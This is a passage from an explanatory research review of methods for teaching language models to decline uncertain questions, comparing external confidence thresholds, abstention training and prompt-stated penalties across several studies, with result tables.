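An external threshold needs questions with known answers to enforce a particular level of certainty. Without rescaling, a threshold of 0.75 on P(True) scored about 40 points per 100 questions lower than declining every question. In a separate test on OLMo 3, Moon found that 100 labelled questions were too few to beat declining every question at that threshold, but 200 were enough.

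The confidence signal also adds work for every answer. P(True) requires at least one extra query, while semantic entropy, as Zhang and colleagues used it, requires generating ten extra replies and comparing their meanings. A probe adds almost no work per answer, but it needs graded answers to learn from and access to the model's activations, which users of a commercial model don't normally have.

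A model trained to abstain needs none of this once it is in use, but training it also requires labels. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL on 5,000 questions for PopQA and 10,000 for each of the other datasets.

### Must a model learn when to decline?

Mohamadi and colleagues argue that "effective abstention requires training-time intervention, not inference-time instruction". The semantic entropy results contradict part of this claim, because the models' own answers, before any abstention training, contained enough information to choose which questions to answer about as well as TruthRL did. But that choice was made by applying a threshold to semantic entropy, not by instructing the model in the prompt, and prompted models often fail to use the confidence information they have.

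There is also some evidence that training can improve the abstaining itself. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on competition maths, a penalty of 1 removed about 5 wrong answers per 100 problems but only about 1 right answer. The models trained with and without the penalty had practised the same kind of problem, so most of this difference probably comes from well-chosen abstentions.

They also compared their models with one trained to state its confidence, discarding its answers when that confidence fell below a threshold. When errors carried no penalty, the two approaches scored about the same, which suggests that the models answered about equally well. When errors did carry a penalty, the models trained to abstain scored higher. This conflicts with the finding that a good threshold is as effective as training at selecting which questions to answer, though stated confidence may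 be a weaker signal than semantic entropy. They also trained a separate model for each penalty, so differences in the answers may explain some of the gap.

Selecting well without abstention training has so far been shown only for short factual questions and small open models. Zhang and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and Moon's 12 checkpoints are no larger. In more exploratory tests on eight other models with up to 32 billion weights, Moon's threshold scored above the "I abstain" line in seven at t = 0.75. Neither study tested frontier models or questions that come with documents. Longer replies would also need a different method, because a reply with twenty claims may be mostly right, and a threshold that withholds the whole reply would discard the correct claims along with the errors.

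## Can a trained model change its caution when the prompt asks?

Abstention training builds a level of caution into a model's weights, but users may want different levels. A wrong answer can do more harm to someone checking a drug dose than to someone doing a crossword. Mohamadi and colleagues obtained different levels by training a separate model for each wrong-answer penalty, which multiplies the compute needed for training. Training one model to abstain more when the prompt states a higher penalty or confidence threshold would take less compute. In most experiments so far, such models have responded weakly or erratically to the number in the prompt.

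Prompting and training overlap, because developers often include an instruction in the prompt when they train a model to abstain. This can teach the model how to respond to that particular instruction, but the model may not respond sensibly when a user rewords the instruction or changes a number in it.

### Restoring obedience after teaching refusal

An early method that combined prompting and training addressed the simpler problem of getting a model to obey an abstention instruction at all. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) gave Llama-2-Chat-7B a passage with each question and told it to use only the passage, replying "Not Provided" if the passage was insufficient. A question therefore counted as unknown if the passage didn't contain enough information to answer it, even if the model remembered the answer.

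Li and colleagues call their two-stage method uncertainty-sensitive tuning. The first stage teaches the model to recognize when a passage is insufficient to answer a question. They took 646 examples from a set of ambiguous questions and swapped passages between closely related questions. For instance, a question about the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887 might come with a passage about the theory published in 1905. They trained the model to label each question and passage pair "Sufficient" or "Insufficient".

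After this stage, the model declined more of the unanswerable questions but did much worse on the answerable ones. Li and colleagues suspected that the training had made it less responsive to the rest of the prompt. Training it on ordinary question answering restored its performance on answerable questions but eliminated its abstention (third row of the table).

| Llama-2-Chat-7B | Answerable: correct | Unanswerable: declined |
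|---|---|---|
| Before training | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| After the first stage | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| First stage, then ordinary questions | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| Both stages | 79.7% | 93.0% |

The second stage trains the model to follow every instruction in a prompt. Li and colleagues took 300 questions that require combining several facts and added one of 28 instructions to each, such as a word limit or a required tense. GPT-4 wrote the replies, checked them against all the instructions and rewrote them until they passed. The researchers then trained Llama on these conversations. After both stages, Llama declined 93.0% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4 Turbo, and answered the others about as well.

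The comparison with ordinary training doesn't separate the effect of the extra instructions from that of GPT-4's replies and checking. In another test, where the model had to answer first and then say whether the passage was sufficient, it recognized 84.0% of the insufficient passages after the first stage but only 66.0% after both stages. The instruction is all-or-nothing, so these results don't show whether a model can become somewhat more cautious on request.

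### One model for five penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues tried to use reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3.5-4B to adjust its caution to a penalty stated in the prompt. They trained it on competition maths, picking each penalty at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the five penalties, compared with 34 points across the five separately trained models.

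They explain the weak response by working out what happens if a model ignores the number. Its average reward during training is then

share correct − 3.6 × share wrong,

because 3.6 is the average of the five penalties. This is the same reward it would get from training at a fixed penalty of 3.6, so a model can do fairly well by learning one intermediate level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model at that fixed penalty for comparison, and it slightly outperformed the one trained on varying penalties.

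The scores of the separately trained models suggest that there was little to gain from adjusting to the stated penalty. The five models average 0.68 points per problem when each is used at its own penalty, while the model trained at λ = 2 averages 0.65 across all five penalties. Switching between policies therefore adds only about 0.03 points per problem, mostly at λ = 10. The model was already right on nearly nine in ten of these problems, so its best policy didn't change much until the penalty for errors was very high.

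By the same calculation, switching would gain about 0.1 points per question on the medical questions, where the models trained at different penalties differed much more in their behaviour. Training would reward a conditioned model more for learning to use the penalty there, but Mohamadi and colleagues report this experiment only for maths.

### Linking the reward to a stated threshold

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Jiayun Wu and colleagues, used reinforcement learning with a threshold in the prompt, as a different team did in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. According to Moon, the study found that the model's decisions remained insensitive to the threshold. Applying a threshold to the model's confidence afterwards did improve its scores.

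A later experiment included a control that shows whether linking the reward to the threshold makes a difference. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) gave a correct answer 1 − t points for a threshold t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0, which is the usual scoring rule on another scale. They trained Qwen3-14B on 504 TriviaQA questions in four ways, with three runs of each. In every run, the model saw each question three times and wrote eight replies each time. The prompt stated a threshold of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90.

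Two versions kept a question's threshold the same all three times it appeared. They differed in whether training compared each reply with three others or with all seven. A third version showed each question once at every threshold. The control used the same prompts as the third version but always calculated the reward with t = 0.75, whatever threshold the prompt gave.

The table gives coverage on 200 other TriviaQA questions. The last two rows are external thresholds, described below.

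| Share of questions answered | t = 0.60 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.85 | t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in the prompt | 78% | 78% | 77% | 75% |
| One threshold per question, groups of four | 28% | 28% | 28% | 25% |
| One threshold per question, groups of eight | 33% | 34% | 32% | 29% |
| All three thresholds | 30% | 30% | 29% | 25% |
| All three thresholds, fixed reward (control) | 46% | 48% | 45% | 43% |
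| Untrained, external threshold on P(True) | 47% | 24% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Trained selector | 46% | 34% | 19% | 1% |

Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious overall, but the stated threshold still hardly affected how often it answered. Terven and colleagues ran their main test on 2,000 questions, using thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which were not in the training. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by 2.03 percentage points in the version trained on all three thresholds and by 2.23 points in the control. The control's reward gave it no reason to distinguish between thresholds, so the small response in both versions may be left over from the original model.

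The version whose reward followed the threshold scored 3.6 points per 100 questions higher than the control on this scale. But the 99% interval runs from −2.2 to 8.4, and the difference was negative in one of the three runs. Training varied too much between runs for this to establish an improvement.

### How the threshold can drop out of the reward

Terven and colleagues point out that the threshold can have no effect, because this training scores each reply relative to the others in its group. Suppose all eight replies are answers, five right and three wrong. At t = 0.6, a right answer earns 0.4 and a wrong one loses 0.6. At t = 0.9, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. In both cases a right answer scores 0.43 points above the average of the other seven, so the update is the same.

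Replacing one of the wrong answers with an abstention makes the threshold matter again. The other seven replies average 0.11 points at t = 0.6 and −0.19 at t = 0.9, while the abstention earns 0. Training therefore discourages the abstention at the lower threshold and encourages it at the higher one. But this requires the model to answer in some replies to a question and abstain in others. The scale used by Mohamadi and colleagues has a similar problem, because in a group with no abstentions, a higher penalty makes the update larger without making abstention more likely.

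This plausibly explains the weak response, though Terven and colleagues don't claim to have shown that it was the cause. Their automatic grading could also have interfered. It required an exact match with a listed answer, and when they reviewed 150 test replies, they judged 40 correct that the grader had marked wrong. The reward used the same kind of matching, so training probably penalized some good answers.

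They had more success with a selector, a separately trained copy of the model that estimates whether an answer is right. They trained it on 8,000 answers from the original model, whose weights they left unchanged. They then withheld answers whose estimates fell below a threshold set outside the model, so raising the threshold could only reduce coverage.

On the 2,000 TriviaQA questions, the selector answered 30.9% with a risk of 14.5%, averaged over the two thresholds. With an external threshold on its P(True), the original model answered 20.2% with a risk of 23.0%. Fitting a new curve to P(True) with the selector's training labels didn't help, so the selector's advantage came from learning a better signal. Each selector run took about 40 minutes, compared with two hours for a reinforcement-learning run. But on Natural Questions, which wasn't used in training or rescaling, the selector still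 scored below the baseline of always abstaining.

### Training on two thresholds

Moon avoided the problem with group rewards by using supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the target response for each threshold. The main model was the released OLMo 3 7B, and the training set contained 2,276 TriviaQA questions. Each question appeared under four prompts: no rule, an instruction never to abstain, and the scoring rule at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The target was always an answer under the first two prompts. Under the scoring rule, the target was an answer if the original model's rescaled P(True) was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

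Moon trained three copies this way and tested them on the 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. In a follow-up, Moon trained another copy using the rule at four thresholds. The table shows how often the copies answered, counting a reply as an abstention only if it abstained in the first sentence. The last column gives the share of questions on which the original model's rescaled P(True) was above t, the condition for answering in the training targets.

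| Threshold | Trained at 0.5 and 0.9 | Trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | Rescaled P(True) above t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.4 | – | 54% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.7 | – | 7% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |

The models trained at two thresholds could change their caution between prompts they had seen in training. They answered about 99% of questions when told never to abstain, 31% at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9. But they answered only 17% at 0.3, fewer than at the stricter 0.5. Across six thresholds, they abstained at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on about 15% of questions.

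The training examples may explain the excess caution. At a threshold of 0.9, only 3.3% of the questions had an answer as their target, so the prompt for 0.9 was effectively an instruction to always decline. Across the two thresholds, "I don't know" was the target about 70% of the time. The models may have learned to decline most questions whenever the rule contained an unfamiliar number.

At 0.75, these models declined 99% of the questions, so they scored about the same as the always-abstain baseline. Moon also compared them with three ways of prompting the untrained model: the "I abstain" line, eight worked examples, and a request to state a probability before deciding. The trained models didn't beat the best of these. The difference was −0.2 points per 100 questions, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of −2.2.

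Moon then tested how well the models had learned which questions to decline. They chose better than a simple rule based on a question's type and popularity, but no better than copies trained on another model's labels. They had apparently learned which questions are hard for models in general, rather than which ones OLMo 3 would get wrong.

The training at least added caution only when the prompt called for it. Accuracy didn't fall when the prompt forbade abstaining, and the models abstained slightly less than before when the prompt gave no threshold.

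### One line undoes the caution

The caution also depended on the exact wording. Putting "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the trained models' coverage at 0.75 from 1% to 93% or 94%. The line had a similar effect on the untrained model, so training neither created nor removed this weakness. The table compares the wording used in training with several others.

| Share of questions answered | Untrained OLMo 3 | Three trained copies |
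|---|---|---|
| Training wording, t = 0.75 | 38% | 1% |
| The same, with the brevity line | 97% | 93–94% |
| The same, with the "I abstain" line | 3% | 5–7% |
| "I don't know" if below 75%, with points listed | 2% | 1–2% |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 93% | 30–47% |
| Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | 40% | 32–38% |
| Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | 42% | 32–39% |
| Penalty of 4 (t = 0.8) | 46% | 36–42% |

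A penalty of 3 and a threshold of 0.75 mean the same thing, yet the trained models answered about a third of the questions under one wording and almost none under the other. Raising the penalty also didn't make them answer fewer questions. The effect of the brevity line is more worrying for developers, because someone might add that line for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The model would then answer nearly every question, even with the instruction to be cautious still in the prompt.

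### More thresholds and another model

The copy trained at four thresholds did better. It answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, and its decisions were inconsistent across thresholds on only 0.1% of questions. It also beat the always-abstain baseline at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, which it wasn't trained on, but not at 0.75. This was a single run, and it used 50% more training examples, so the improvement might come from the extra examples as well as the extra thresholds.

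The model still failed a test that Moon had set before the run. At each threshold left out of training, its decisions were supposed to match the P(True) rule's decisions at that threshold more closely than the rule's decisions at the neighbouring trained thresholds, but they never did. A consistent bias towards caution could partly explain the failure. At 0.6, for example, the model answered 19% of questions, close to the 18% that the P(True) rule would answer at 0.7. A model that acts as if every threshold were somewhat stricter than it is would fail this test even if it correctly became more cautious as the threshold rose.

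The instruction to be brief also undid this model's caution, raising its coverage at the 0.75 threshold to 93%. Training on more thresholds therefore helped the model handle new threshold values but not this new wording.

Moon also trained OLMo 3 to state better-calibrated confidence, so that a developer could apply an external threshold to it. This failed too, as two of the three copies stated 29% confidence for almost every answer.

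Both methods worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, in one run each on 500 questions. After training at 0.5 and 0.9, the model scored 8.8 points per 100 questions at 0.75, up from −5.4 before training. It scored 7.4 when a threshold was applied to its trained confidence instead. The model also did better when trained on its own labels than on another model's, so it had learned something specific to itself.

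Qwen's training examples were more varied. It was right more often on the training questions, and at 0.9 the target was an answer for 29% of them, compared with 3.3% for OLMo 3. Qwen could therefore learn which questions to answer even under the stricter rule. This is only a possible reason for the difference, since there was only one run.

### Too little training, or a harder problem?

These results might reflect the limits of small training runs. Moon trained a small set of added weights on a few thousand questions, Terven and colleagues used 504 questions, and the maths model had little to gain from using the penalty. If this is the main problem, more thresholds, more varied questions and rewards that depend more strongly on the threshold should produce a model that follows thresholds it wasn't trained on. The improvement from two thresholds to four and the Qwen result both support this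 explanation. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' tests support it too, because they abstained more as the threshold rose, though their developers may have achieved that in some other way.

The other possibility is that following a stated threshold is hard to learn in general, because a model can get most of the reward in easier ways. It can learn one overall level of caution, or a fixed rate of abstention for each familiar prompt. If so, more training would improve results on familiar prompts, but the model would still fail on new wordings and new kinds of question. The brevity and penalty results fit this prediction, and the maths model's weak response fits the idea that models learn an easier policy in training.

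The separately trained maths models show that a model can learn the right behaviour for each penalty. Getting a single model to switch between those behaviours based on a number is harder. But the evidence that this is difficult in general is weaker than it looks, because Moon trained with only one wording of the threshold, as did Terven and colleagues, so their models had no chance to learn that other wordings mean the same thing.

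An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying both the threshold and the wording during training, then testing the model on new wordings. If the problem is too little training, the model should decline roughly the same questions whether a new prompt states a threshold of 0.75 or a penalty of 3, and a request for brevity should make little difference. If the difficulty is general, the model would have to learn each new wording separately.
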